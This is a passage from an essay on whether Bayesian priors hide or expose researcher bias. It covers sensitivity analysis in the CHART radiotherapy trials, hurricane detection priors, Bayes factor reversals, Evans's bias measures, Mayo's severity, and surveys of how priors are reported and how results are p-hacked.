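For A, the posterior is 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.08. For C, the same calculation with 0.99 in place of 0.01 gives 0.90, so C's opinion hardly changes. A and C began with the same opinion of the drug, heard the same report and reasoned correctly, but they now disagree sharply. A has ended up close to B, who started at the opposite extreme. A fourth viewer, who suspected that a rival company pays the commentator to attack safe drugs in particular, would become more confident in the drug after hearing him.

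More reports of the same kind would increase the disagreement between A and C. If the commentator made ten and the viewers treated them as independent, A would be practically certain that the drug was unsafe, while C would still give it a 0.89 probability of being safe.

The example is consistent with the convergence theorems, which guarantee agreement only about what the data can eventually settle. If A and C each allow some chance that the other is right about the commentator, they may come to agree that he attacks every drug he mentions. They would then agree about his future broadcasts, but this would not tell them whether this drug is safe.

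Jaynes thought that science was largely free of this problem. Gelman (2017), in *Ed Jaynes outta control*, quotes him as saying that scientists reach agreement quickly because they trust their colleagues to be honest and to spot possible errors. Jaynes added that an experiment turns out to have been wrong only about once in a decade. Gelman found this disturbing, and the dispute over Bem's experiments is a clear counterexample. The sceptics were in roughly C's position. They doubted how Bem had produced his data, so further reports of the same kind would hardly have changed their minds.

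### Sceptics and enthusiasts in clinical trials

Analysts can test whether the choice of prior still matters by repeating the analysis with other priors, a method called sensitivity analysis. If every reasonable prior leads to the same conclusion, readers need not care which one the analyst holds or why.

Deciding which priors are reasonable is difficult. Mayo remarks that analysts who report that their conclusion holds across a range of priors also chose the range. Medical statisticians have reduced that freedom by using priors with fixed definitions. In *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994) centre a sceptical prior on no effect and give only a small probability, such as 5 per cent, to an effect as large as the one the investigators hope to find. They centre an enthusiastic prior on that hoped-for effect and give a 5 per cent probability to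 the treatment having no benefit or causing harm. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a British review of methods for assessing health technology, recommends such archetypal priors to mark out the range of reasonable opinion. It warns that subjective priors tend to show predictable biases, and that nobody should take a prior seriously unless its evidential basis is explicit.

Two British trials in the 1990s, one in lung cancer and the other in head and neck cancer, used priors like these while they were still recruiting. They tested CHART, a form of radiotherapy that gave many small doses over 12 days instead of the conventional six weeks or so. According to *Monitoring of large randomised clinical trials*, the organisers asked the participating clinicians beforehand how large a difference they expected, and turned their answers into a sceptical and an enthusiastic prior. The monitoring committee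 met once a year and combined both priors with the results so far, so it could ask whether a good result for CHART would persuade even someone who held the sceptical prior.

The lung cancer trial enrolled 563 patients. Survival at two years was 29 per cent with CHART and 20 per cent with conventional treatment. The hazard ratio, the death rate with CHART divided by the death rate with conventional treatment, was 0.76, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.92.

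Suppose the hoped-for effect is a 25 per cent lower death rate, or a hazard ratio of 0.75. A sceptical reader could use a prior for the log hazard ratio with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.175, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of a hazard ratio below 0.75. On the same scale, the trial's estimate is −0.274 with a standard error of 0.097. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the trial's estimate, weighted by precision. The trial gets 77 per cent of the weight, so the posterior mean is −0.21, or a hazard ratio of 0.81.

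A hypothetical earlier meeting shows what the sceptic contributes. If the committee had also met after 80 deaths and seen a hazard ratio of 0.60, the standard error on the log scale would have been about 0.22, and the result would have been significant, with a p-value of 0.02.

| | Trial result alone | With sceptical prior | With enthusiastic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined early result: hazard ratio | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
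| Probability that CHART helps at all | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| Final result: hazard ratio | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Probability that CHART helps at all | 0.998 | 0.994 | over 0.999 |

At the imagined early meeting, the sceptic would have had some reason to continue the trial. By the end, the sceptic and the enthusiast would both have been almost sure that CHART helped, and disagreed only about how much. The sceptic's estimate hardly changed between the two meetings, while the raw estimate moved from 0.60 to 0.76.

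*Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog about the American drug regulator's plans for Bayesian trials, distinguishes two kinds of sceptical prior. One is centred on zero, like the one used here, and describes a world where most effects are small. The other is centred on a negative value, so that the treatment is more likely to harm than to help. With a prior centred on a death rate 10 per cent higher under CHART, and the same spread as before, the final estimate would be 0.83. A reader who started with this more pessimistic prior would have reached practically the same conclusion.

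Used this way, a prior does not disclose anyone's bias. The analyst states a sceptical prior and an enthusiastic one for readers who might hold those views, and may hold neither. Mayo's journalist could do the same with GM crops, and would only have to know how far informed people disagree, not how prejudiced she was herself.

### Hurricanes and missing records

Sensitivity analysis can also show that the prior never stops mattering. In Kadane's hurricane study, small changes to one prior made the estimated trend rise, stay flat or fall. *Impact of Beliefs About Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Detection* (Tokdar, Grossmann and colleagues, 2011), which Kadane also co-wrote, examines how beliefs about detection affect conclusions about the number of storms since the 1870s. The raw counts go up, but earlier published estimates of the missed storms supported a wide range of trends.

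Some invented figures show why more records of the same kind would not help. Suppose observers on ships and coasts recorded 5 storms a year in the 1880s, and satellites, which miss none, now record 10. If the observers detected 80 per cent of storms, there were about 6 a year in the 1880s, and storms have become more frequent. If they detected half, there were 10, and the frequency has not changed. If they detected 40 per cent, there were 12.5, and storms have become rarer. A thousand years of records made in the old way would establish the recorded rate of 5 a year very precisely, but would leave the detection rate and the true number of storms as uncertain as before, because the record depends only on their product.

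The prior on detection therefore determines the answer, however long the record. It is also plainly a background assumption, which researchers could improve by studying shipping routes or old logbooks but not by disclosing their views on climate change. Tokdar and colleagues called the evidence on the trend ambiguous.

In *A consensus–but it's a consensus of uncertainty*, Gelman compared an agreement that nobody knows the hurricane trend with his 2024 election model for *The Economist*, which gave the two presidential candidates about an even chance. A forecast that an election will be close is informative, and the election was close, though some people took the forecast as giving up. The comparison is only partly apt, because the election model reached 50 per cent by combining many polls, while the hurricane record can't distinguish between the trends at all.

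Hennig and Gelman had listed consensus among the virtues of good statistics. Replying to Kadane in the comments, Hennig explained that he meant scientists should present results in a way that lets others examine and accept them, not that anyone should press them to agree. He thought the best consensus is one that remains stable under criticism. Sensitivity analysis serves Hennig's aim and Kadane's equally well, since it shows each reader which assumption leads to which trend. Another commenter, Matt, accused researchers who attribute extreme weather to climate change of adjusting their priors until the result looks alarming but not absurd. He gave no example, but publishing a range of priors protects against this practice.

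### Bayes factors that change sides

Lovric's equations show when the choice of prior stops mattering, although his proof that a wide enough prior can reverse a Bayes factor seems to imply that it matters for every test.

For an average that lies z standard errors from zero, his Bayes factor in favour of no effect depends on the number of observations n and the prior's standard deviation t only through k = nt². When k is 0 the factor is 1, because a prior squeezed entirely on to zero is the same hypothesis as no effect. As the prior widens, the factor falls until k = z² − 1. It then rises without limit and passes 1 again at the flip point k*, which solves

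(1 + k*) ln(1 + k*) = z²k*.

For a result that only just reaches significance, with z = 1.96, the factor never falls below about 0.47, so no normal prior centred on zero can make the data favour an effect by more than about 2 to 1. Such a result is weak evidence for an effect under every prior of this kind, and it is not very surprising that changing the prior can reverse it. In Lovric's example, with z = 2 and 50 observations, a popular default prior, a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.707, gives a Bayes factor of 1.00, almost exactly at the flip point. Scales of 0.6 and 1 give factors of about 0.9 and 1.3.

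If there is a real effect, z grows with the number of observations, and the flip point grows extremely fast. For an average that stays at 0.2 with a variance of 1, Lovric's equation gives the following.

| Observations | z | Prior standard deviation beyond which the data favour no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 225 | 3 | 6.0 |
| 400 | 4 | 149 |

With 100 observations, two sensible analysts can reach opposite conclusions. With 400, an analyst would favour no effect only if they expected effects of around 150 standard deviations, which nobody does. The paradox is therefore a problem for small studies and borderline results, which make up much of the literature in many fields.

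The choice of prior can also matter in a very large study if the effect is tiny. In Lovric's trial with 5,000 observations, the average is 0.028, so a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.707 gives a Bayes factor of about 7.3 in favour of no effect. Someone who cares about effects of 0.03 should use a prior that gives them more weight.

### Measuring what a prior has settled in advance

An analyst can calculate before a study how likely the prior is to produce the wrong verdict. *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* (2021) sets out a way of doing this developed by Michael Evans, a statistician at the University of Toronto. It starts from the principle of evidence, which says that data are evidence for a value if they raise its probability and evidence against it if they lower that probability.

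Evans then defines two kinds of bias. A study is biased against a hypothesis if it would probably fail to find evidence for the hypothesis when the hypothesis is true. It is biased in favour of a hypothesis if it would probably fail to find evidence against the hypothesis when the truth differs from it by an amount that matters. In this further sense, "bias" describes a prior together with a planned number of observations and implies nothing about anybody's wishes.

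Take the hypothesis of no effect, and a study with 100 observations and a variance of 1. The prior for the effect is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation t. If t is 10, k is 10,000, and the data count as evidence for no effect whenever

z² < ln(1 + k) × (1 + k)/k = 9.21,

that is, whenever the average lies within 3.03 standard errors of zero. Suppose the true effect is 0.2, or two standard errors. The average then varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and it falls below 3.03 about 85 per cent of the time. If t is 0.2, the limit is 1.42 standard errors, and the average falls inside it about 28 per cent of the time.

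| Prior standard deviation t | Evidence for no effect when the true effect is 0.2 | Evidence for an effect when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% | 16% |
| 1 | 56% | 3% |
| 10 | 85% | 0.2% |

Here a wide prior makes the study very likely to miss an effect of 0.2, even though it looks open-minded. Narrowing the prior reduces that risk but raises the risk of finding an effect that isn't there. Evans therefore advises analysts to base the prior on what they know rather than on the bias it produces, calculate both biases, and collect more data if either is too large. With t still at 10, the chance of missing the effect falls from 85 per cent to about 23 per cent with 400 observations and to less than 1 per cent with 900.

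Readers don't need to know that the man who chose t = 10 held shares in a competitor. From his stated t and sample size, they can calculate that he was likely to find no effect even if the treatment had a modest one. If his study still found evidence for an effect, the result would be all the more convincing, because the study was so unlikely to produce it by mistake.

Someone still has to say which differences matter. If the smallest effect worth knowing about were 0.5, the same wide prior would wrongly produce evidence for no effect only about 2.5 per cent of the time, so an interested party could make the bias look harmless by setting that threshold high. Evans argues that investigators who cannot say what difference would matter do not understand what they are measuring well enough to draw formal conclusions about it. That demand is fair, and readers can check a threshold more easily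 than a prior, because patients and doctors can discuss how large a benefit must be to be worthwhile.

The paper describes this control of bias as essentially frequentist. It involves working out how often a study would mislead if a given hypothesis were true, much as a frequentist does when choosing the sample size for a significance test.

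## Do methods without priors avoid bias?

Evans uses a frequentist calculation to check a Bayesian analysis, and a frequentist might ask why the analysis needs a prior at all. Researchers who use significance tests never have to state how probable a hypothesis is, so they cannot introduce a prejudice at that step. Lemuel Moyé, a medical methodologist whom Sprenger quotes, feared that Bayesian methods would let claims with too little evidence "sneak in through the back door" as priors.

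### Good's carpet

The best-known Bayesian answer comes from I. J. Good, who published a paper in 1976 called *The Bayesian Influence, or How to Sweep Subjectivism Under the Carpet*. QuoteProject, a quotation website, credits him with a fuller wording, without saying where he wrote it, in which subjectivists are open about their judgements but the objectivist "sweeps them under the carpet by calling assumptions knowledge". Mayo, once Good's colleague, recalls in *Objectivity and Auditing* that he used to make fun of frequentists for denying that they used any judgements.

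Good claimed that frequentists rely on judgements and that only Bayesians are open about theirs. Sprenger supports the first claim by listing what goes into a significance test. Somebody has to choose the test, although the result looks free of personal judgement because everyone who runs the same test on the same data gets the same p-value. The table shows some of the choices, including two not on Sprenger's list.

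| Judgement | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| How to model the outcome | Each patient has recovered or has not | Each patient has a score for improvement |
| Direction of the test | One-sided: p = 0.029 in Bem's eighth experiment | Two-sided: p = 0.058 in the same experiment |
| Size of effect to plan for | A rise of 7.5 points in blood pressure: 50 patients per group | A rise of 3 points: about 310 patients per group |
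| When to stop collecting data | After six coin tosses: p = 0.11 | At the first head: p = 0.03 |
| Threshold for a finding | p below 0.05, as in psychology | p below about one in a million, as in particle physics |

The fourth row is an example by Steven Goodman, a critic of p-values, retold in the LessWrong post *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*. A coin lands tails five times and then heads. If the researcher planned six tosses, a fair coin would give at least five tails with probability 7/64, or 11 per cent. If the researcher planned to toss until the first head, a fair coin would give at least five tails first with probability 1/32, or 3 per cent. The same tosses are significant at the 5 per cent level under the second plan but not the first. A Bayesian who compares a fair coin with one that lands tails 80 per cent of the time gets a Bayes factor of about 4.2 in favour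 of the unfair coin under either plan.

Sprenger adds that the usual test treats the two hypotheses unequally. It can give evidence against "no effect", but a non-significant result only counts as a failure to find an effect. He considers this unequal treatment a value judgement on contentious questions, such as whether some factor contributes to global warming, because the test could never give policymakers evidence that the factor is harmless.

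Good's first claim is therefore correct, and the number of choices can be very large. In Celeux and colleagues, the statistician Julie Josse cites an analysis of microbiome data that could have been done in more than 200 million ways.

Good's second claim is only partly correct. Bayesians also have to choose a model, and Sprenger points out that their priors depend on it. He describes a stated prior as the degrees of belief a statistician would have if the model were true, although she probably thinks it false. She can state her prior in full without explaining the model. Good's claim holds most clearly for the size of the effect. A frequentist can plan a trial around a 7.5-point rise and never mention it in the published paper, but a Bayesian can't calculate a Bayes factor without stating which effects are plausible.

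### Mayo's reply to the "dirty hands" argument

Silver complained that frequentists naively assume they have no biases. Mayo called this complaint illogical in her quiz post on Error Statistics. Silver found no place for bias in the frequentist's final report, but frequentists leave it out on purpose, after working to keep bias from affecting the data. Fisher's use of coin tosses to assign wheat to plots makes sense only if researchers might otherwise favour one kind of wheat.

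*Objectivity and Auditing* answers a more general argument, which it calls "dirty hands". According to this argument, the choices people must make when they design experiments and tests are subjective, because they may reflect people's beliefs and aims. Whether data count as evidence depends on those choices, so every statistical inference is partly subjective. Some people go on to conclude that frequentists have no right to complain about degrees of belief.

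Mayo accepts that judgements are everywhere. She says anyone could put "so-and-so judges that" in front of any sentence, so adding it cannot separate well-tested claims from badly tested ones. In her view, the argument depends on the mistaken assumption that nobody can work out how a choice affects the conclusion. Using pounds on a bathroom scale is a convention, but the reading still depends on how much you weigh.

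Her main example is a test that is unlikely to detect a risk. Suppose a manufacturer says that its drug would be a worry only if it raised blood pressure by 7.5 points. It gives the drug to 50 patients and a placebo to 50 others. If blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

√(15²/50 + 15²/50) = 3 points.

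A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level will find a rise only if the observed difference is above 1.645 × 3, or about 4.9 points. The test's power is the chance that it finds a true rise of a given size. If the drug raises blood pressure by 7.5 points, the power is 80 per cent, which is a conventional target. If the drug raises it by 3 points, the power is only 26 per cent. With 450 patients in each group, the power to find a 3-point rise would be 91 per cent.

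The manufacturer may have chosen 50 patients because it hoped to find nothing, because it had no money for more, or because an official picked the number. Mayo argues that a critic doesn't need to know the reason. Anyone with the sample size and the standard deviation can work out that the trial would probably miss a 3-point rise.

This also weakens Sprenger's complaint about non-significant results. Suppose the trial finds a difference of 2 points, with a p-value of 0.25, and the manufacturer announces that it found no significant rise. If the true rise were 7.5 points, the trial would have found a difference above 2 points 97 per cent of the time, so the result is good evidence that the rise is smaller than 7.5 points. If the true rise were 3 points, the trial would have found a difference above 2 points only 63 per cent of the time, so the result gives little reason to rule out a 3-point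 rise. Mayo calls such figures severity, the probability that a test would have given a result less favourable to a claim if the claim were false. Sprenger's criticism is directed at the common textbook form of testing and is much less effective against Mayo's.

Mayo then asks what comparable check exists for a degree of belief. She separates two meanings of "subjective", that a number measures somebody's belief and that nobody can check it. She quotes Egon Pearson, a founder of modern testing theory, who said that any prior probabilities he gave would be guesses and might be very different at different times. He found it hard to see how anyone could put them "to experimental test".

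Part of her check does work for priors, however. Suppose the manufacturer is a Bayesian and gives the rise a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. Its probability of a rise above 3 points is 0.13 per cent before the trial and 0.16 per cent after, so the trial did nothing to lower it. A doctor whose prior has a standard deviation of 5 points would have started at 27 per cent and ended at 28. Readers who know either prior can work out that most of that probability, whether low or high, was there before the trial. They can also ask which records of similar drugs justify a standard deviation of 1 point.

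Nobody can check whether the manufacturer sincerely holds that prior, or whether it sincerely thinks that only a 7.5-point rise matters. Mayo's reply defeats the argument that all methods are equally subjective, since some choices have consequences that anyone can calculate and others do not. But it doesn't show that a published prior with stated grounds is uncheckable. Her reply is strongest against priors like Pearson's guesses.

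### How probable a claim is and how well someone has tested it

The manufacturer's 0.16 per cent could be right, since similar drugs may hardly ever raise blood pressure by 3 points. But the trial would still be a poor test of the question, and Mayo thinks statistics should report how good the test was.

In *statistical science and philosophy of science where should they meet* (2014), Mayo traces this idea to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations support a theory only if they result from serious attempts to refute it. Popper also spoke of sincere attempts, but Mayo takes this as a requirement on the test, not on the scientist's state of mind, because sincerely looking for flaws is not enough. A researcher who badly wants to find out whether the drug is dangerous still has only a 26 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point rise with 50 patients per group.

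Her example in *Objectivity and Auditing* is Einstein. His general theory of relativity predicted that light passing near the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure from Newton's physics. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington led the effort to measure this during the 1919 solar eclipse. When someone asked Einstein what he would have thought if Eddington had not found the effect, he replied that he would have felt sorry for the Lord, because "the theory is correct".

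A Bayesian could say that Einstein had a high prior, which a negative result would have lowered only a little. Mayo allows this but doubts that anyone could make it precise. Einstein's confidence rested on the whole picture of curved space and time, and it is unclear whether the prior would apply to that picture or to the predicted deflection of 1.75 arcseconds. She thinks it more important that Einstein, though sure of the theory, would have known that its prediction about light had not yet passed a severe test, so the eclipse observations were still needed.

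The severity of the test depended on the precision of the photographs. If measurement errors had a standard deviation of 1 arcsecond, a result of 1.75 or more would turn up about one time in five even if Newton's figure of about 0.87 were correct. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would turn up about five times in a million. Neither probability depends on how strongly anyone believed in relativity.

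In a simple case like this, Bayesians can make the same distinction by reporting a Bayes factor separately from the posterior, as they could with BICEP2. The two sides disagree more when the researcher decides when to stop while the data are coming in. If there is no effect, someone who tests after every 20 patients, up to 100, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will wrongly find one about 14 per cent of the time, not 5. For Mayo, the extra looks make the test less severe. A Bayes factor calculated from the final data doesn't depend on them. Bayesians can reply that if there is no effect, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 in favour of one is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher looks. That is a good answer about stopping, but it doesn't help if the researcher measured several outcomes and published the best one, because the published data are then a biased selection.

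### What frequentists have to disclose

Mayo's calculations depend on the number of patients, which readers can see in almost any published trial. They also depend on how often the researcher looked at the results and what the researcher left out, which readers cannot see.

Strevens writes in *Knowledge Machine* that Eddington very much wanted Einstein's theory to be true. He admired its mathematical beauty, and as a Quaker and pacifist he hoped it would soften British hostility to German science after the war. When he analyzed the eclipse photographs, he gave considerable weight to a few poor images from the island of Príncipe and almost none to a set from Brazil that gave a result close to Newton's figure. In 1923 the American astronomer W. W. Campbell wrote of this analysis that "the logic of the situation does not seem entirely clear".

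There were technical reasons for distrusting the Brazilian set of photographs, and nobody can now say how much Eddington's hopes affected his decision to exclude it. If he had stated a prior of 0.9 for relativity, readers would have known that he favoured the theory, but not that he had set photographs aside. They could not have learned this from an error rate calculated from the remaining photographs either. Campbell could object because the astronomers had published the rejected measurements and their reasons for rejecting them.

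Mayo therefore needs researchers to be open, as Silver does. She approves of a proposal by the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn that every paper state how the researchers chose the sample size and report all data exclusions, experimental conditions and measures. She adds that such reports are useful only to people who care about error rates, since readers need a way to judge a result from a statement like "we looked five times".

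Asking researchers to report how many patients they dropped seems more realistic than asking them to state their biases. They know how many they dropped, but research on the bias blind spot suggests that they don't know how much their wishes have influenced their opinions. They could lie about either, but a colleague or a laboratory record can expose a lie about dropped patients.

Mayo doesn't think full openness is enough. She imagines leading experts who reach rival conclusions, each completely open about many priors and models, and expects "a battle of the experts" that the most persuasive will win. Her worry also applies to frequentist experts who use different models, though she would say that they at least agree on what would count as an error.

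### Virtues in place of "objective" and "subjective"

Gelman and Hennig think that the labels "subjective" and "objective" encourage people to hide their choices. Scientists whose methods others call subjective must either deny it or defend subjectivity as a principle, and many prefer to hide their decisions. Software makes this easier by giving the impression that one click produces the single correct analysis, although users still decide how to code the data and which data to exclude.

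Gelman and Hennig would replace "objectivity" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They add the investigation of stability, which includes repeating an analysis with other choices. The new terms don't exclude one another, so a researcher can be impartial by considering several perspectives. For instance, a person who compares statistical methods by computer simulation has often invented one of them and may favour it, so they suggest asking the inventors of all the methods to propose simulations.

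With or without a prior, the manufacturer would have to explain why it planned for 7.5 points and consider doctors who worry about 3. When John Park warned of "poisoned priors" in medical research, Gelman gave a similar answer in *More on p-values etc etc etc* (2022). He wrote that researchers should explicitly justify every part of an analysis, including the model for the data, the prior and any assumptions about costs and benefits. That is a fair answer to Park, but it gives up Good's claim that Bayesians are already the ones who are open about their assumptions.

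The French statistician Gilles Celeux raised a further difficulty in a paper with colleagues. He welcomed replacing objectivity with transparency but doubted that Bayesians with complex models could easily achieve it, because the influence of a prior's settings can be very hard to analyse. He compared choosing priors in some of these cases to a "sorcerer's apprentice game". Transparency would then require thorough and demanding sensitivity analyses.

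Celeux's objection weakens Good's position more than Gelman and Hennig's. Ritov's survey analyst could have published her prior for 100,000 people in full, and neither she nor most of her readers would have noticed that it ruled out a link between selection and answers. Gelman concedes something similar in *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019). He says Bayesian inference can go further wrong than other methods "because it is so open", since it will produce a posterior probability for anything. He still prefers it, as long as people treat ridiculous results as a reason to improve the model.

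### Where a researcher's outlook enters

In a comment on Mayo's 2013 post, Hennig wrote that a scientist's outlook belongs mainly in a study's aims, design and hypotheses. He and Gelman make a similar point in their paper, calling it a mistake to treat the prior as "the exclusive gate" for subjectivity.

Mayo took Hennig's comment as support. She replied on Error Statistics that her kind of frequentist methods show these influences best, because readers can see which question the researcher asked and how sensitive the test was. She found it very odd to expect a subjective prior to make an analysis more self-critical, when critics could always have examined these other choices.

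She is right about sensitivity, as the manufacturer's 50 patients show, but her answer is weaker on the choice of question. The manufacturer could put its claim about blood pressure through a severe test, with 450 patients in each group, and still miss a danger that nobody measured, such as depression, just as the researcher studied hospital stays but not life afterwards. A patient who has taken the drug, or a doctor who treats such patients, is more likely to notice the missing question than someone who checks the statistics.

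## Does requiring explicit priors reduce bias in practice?

Silver's advice implies that researchers who have to disclose their priors will report them, that readers will notice the loaded ones, and that researchers who expect this will stop loading them. People who think disclosure only moves bias elsewhere expect researchers to leave the prior out, or adjust it until it gives the answer they want. Or they expect researchers to state an honest prior but let their wishes affect which data they exclude, when they stop collecting data, and which model they choose.

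The cleanest test would be to require priors at a randomly chosen set of journals and compare their articles with other journals' some years later. Without such an experiment, the evidence consists of surveys of researchers, a few allegations, and simulations of what a determined researcher could do without being caught.

### How often researchers report their priors

*A Systematic Review of Bayesian Articles in Psychology* (van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues, 2017) covers 1,579 articles from 1990 to 2015. In 167 of them, researchers used a Bayesian version of a standard method, such as regression, to answer a question about people.

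Of those 167 articles, 52 do not discuss their priors, and another 40 mention them but give too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. Only 75, or 45 per cent, give enough detail. Van de Schoot and colleagues assume that 14 of the 52 used the default priors in their software. Programs such as Mplus and Amos can run a Bayesian analysis without the user entering a prior, and many users may not know that the program has set one for every unknown quantity.

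Authors reported more about their priors when those priors were informative. About a quarter of the articles used priors that were informative to some degree, and 73 per cent of those gave the numbers that define each prior, such as its mean and standard deviation. But 34 per cent gave no source for the information. A reader of such an article might repeat the calculation and still not know whether the prior came from earlier data, a guess or wishful thinking.

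Van de Schoot and colleagues also counted how many authors had repeated their analysis with other priors.

| How the authors described their priors | Articles | Reported a sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Uninformative | 64 | 12 (19%) |
| Did not say | 73 | 3 (4%) |

Authors who said the least about their priors were also the least likely to check whether those priors affected their results. Only three of the 30 articles with informative priors fully described this check.

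None of this shows that anyone was hiding a prejudice. In 46 of the 167 articles, the authors said they chose Bayesian methods at least partly because other methods could not fit their model or ran into computing problems. Only 21 cited the chance to use informative priors. Many of these researchers wanted a method that would run and probably never thought of the prior as a statement about the question or about themselves.

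Medical researchers seem to have done no better. Van de Schoot and colleagues cite Rietbergen's review of 86 Bayesian articles in epidemiological and medical journals from 2005 to 2013, several of which described their methods and results incompletely. In a review of 17 articles on medical devices, only four reported the prior in full and only three reported a sensitivity analysis. Practice may have improved since, and most of these authors had no obligation to report a prior. But the surveys count against the idea that using Bayesian methods makes people open about their assumptions.

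### Would readers notice a rigged prior?

Gelman expects cheating with priors to be rare. He could not recall seeing a case, though he acknowledged that this might be because few people used Bayesian methods. He argues that researchers can quietly exclude data or choose which results to report, whereas everyone will notice the prior. He presented this view as something he would like to believe.

Commenters on his blog in 2020 doubted that everyone sees the prior. One said it was almost impossible to publish a prior in a medical journal, because reviewers ask for objective methods without personal priors. A hearing researcher had found that reviewers accepted subjective priors without comment but regularly asked whether each result was significant. Another pointed out that it is much easier to use the priors in popular software packages than to work out what they do. These are anecdotes, but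 they fit the survey of psychology, where a third of authors didn't discuss their priors.

A stated prior may strongly favour one result without looking unusual. Suppose a researcher has 20 observations with a variance of 1 and a mean of exactly zero. With a normal prior centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the posterior probability of a positive effect is 0.97. That prior would not surprise many psychologists, since the experts whom Stefan and colleagues interviewed had priors that peaked as high as 0.6. A careful reader can still catch the problem by calculating that the prior alone gives a positive effect a probability of 0.994. The data lowered that probability, but an author who reports only the 0.97 can make the data appear to support a positive effect.

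Documented cases of rigged priors are scarce. Kadane published "Misuse of Bayesian Statistics in Court" in *Chance* in 2006, and someone who replied to Gelman linked to a *Chance* article by Kadane as an allegation of this kind of abuse. An allegation from one side of a court case is weak evidence about scientists. *Call for examples*, an online request for examples of working scientists abusing Bayesian statistics, also offered only a court dispute. The main complaint in that dispute seemed to be that somebody had used the same probability distribution on both sides of the equation, which sounds more like a technical error than a loaded prior.

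*A Bayesian Toehold in the New Reference Guide to Epidemiology*, a post on a lawyer's blog, describes another court case, in which an expert witness called Gale said that an opinion on the cause of a claimant's stomach cancer rested on "Bayesian probabilities". Gale's report contained no prior, likelihoods or posterior, and the court excluded Gale's evidence. A judge who insists on seeing the calculation can therefore stop someone from claiming to use Bayesian methods without doing so, but most readers of journals have no such power.

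The most direct testimony against Gelman's expectation came from someone who had worked in the economic research department of a large firm in southern Europe. Colleagues there often spoke of torturing the prior until it "worked". They reported every technical decision, but at the very end of the memo and in the smallest possible type. The story is anonymous and nobody can check it, but if it is true, these analysts rigged their priors even though they disclosed them.

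Honest adjustment may be a more common problem than rigging. One statistician described what happens when an expert collaborator rejects a result as impossible. The statistician can't fully judge the expert's reasons, but trusts the expert and looks for a model the expert will accept. This often improves the analysis, since the expert may know something the model leaves out. But it can also pull results towards what experts already expect, and the prior is a convenient place to make such changes. Nobody involved would call this cheating, so a search for documented abuses would not find it.

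### Honest priors and selected results

Uri Simonsohn, one of the psychologists whose rules for reporting studies Mayo approved, has shown that an honest prior helps little if the researcher selects the results. He and his colleagues once ran an experiment in which listening to the song "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make students 1.4 years younger, with a p-value below 0.05. They produced this absurd result on purpose by looking at the data as they came in, dropping one of the experimental conditions, and picking a convenient variable to adjust for. Trying out samples and analyses until the p-value is low enough is called p-hacking. In *Posterior-Hacking*, Simonsohn (2014) put the same selected data into a Bayesian calculator, and the Bayesian interval supported the rejuvenation as strongly as the conventional one did.

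He then simulated experiments in which there was no effect, and counted how often a researcher would get a p-value below 0.01 and how often a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of an effect. Some Bayesians treat a Bayes factor above 3 as enough to conclude that an effect exists, and with a common default prior the two standards are nearly equivalent. Testing 20 people per group, then adding ten more per group if the first result was disappointing, raised the rate of false findings from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent by p-value and 1.8 per cent by Bayes factor. When the researcher could also choose among three outcome measures, drop a condition and drop outliers, the rates were 20.1 and 20.8 per cent.

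Nobody tampered with the prior in these simulations. Simonsohn concludes that whichever kind of statistics researchers use, readers need to know how they got their data. He quotes a textbook in which Gelman and colleagues write that a full definition of the observed data "should include information on how the observed values arose".

In the treatment example, a favourable trial has a probability of 0.6 if the treatment works and 0.1 if it does not, so one favourable trial raises a prior of 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose the researcher repeats the trial until one is favourable and publishes only that one. Readers will eventually see a favourable trial whether or not the treatment works, so the Bayes factor is 1 and their posterior should stay at 0.2. If the researcher gives up after five trials, the chance of at least one favourable result is 0.99 if the treatment works and 0.41 if it does not. The Bayes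 factor is then 2.4 and the posterior 0.38. Readers who don't know about the other trials will still arrive at 0.6, even if the researcher stated an honest prior.

Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, makes the same argument in general terms. He compares p-hacking to censoring, where some values never reach the analyst and the likelihood has to allow for that. He traces the belief that Bayesians are immune to p-hacking to Savage and two colleagues, who wrote in 1963 that data mean the same whether a researcher planned the sample size or stopped when the data met some condition, provided that the condition was sure to be met eventually. They also gave an example in which stopping does matter, where lions chase away a naturalist who is counting how many of them drink at a pool. Their argument covers a researcher who reports everything collected before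 stopping, but not one who throws away unwelcome results, which is the essence of p-hacking.

A well-founded prior protects readers when a study reports the largest of many results. In Giordano's example, researchers test many colours of jelly bean for a link to acne. Suppose there are 20 colours, none has any effect, and each measurement has a variance of 0.1. The largest of the 20 results will be about 0.59 on average. For a result of that size, a very wide prior gives a posterior probability of 0.97 that the colour has a positive effect. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts most of its probability on tiny effects, lowers this to 0.71 and shrinks the estimate to 0.05. Giordano explains that reporting the posterior for the largest result is legitimate if the effects follow the prior. A default prior that spreads probability over huge effects does not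 protect readers in this way.

Selected results can also bias later priors. Someone who reads about the favourable trial, and doesn't know that the researcher ran up to five trials, will start the next one from 0.6 instead of 0.38. If that trial has a Bayes factor of 6, the posterior will be 0.90 when it should be 0.78. This person's prior is honest, and its published source would satisfy a reviewer who asked for one.

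### How much can a researcher gain by tuning the prior?

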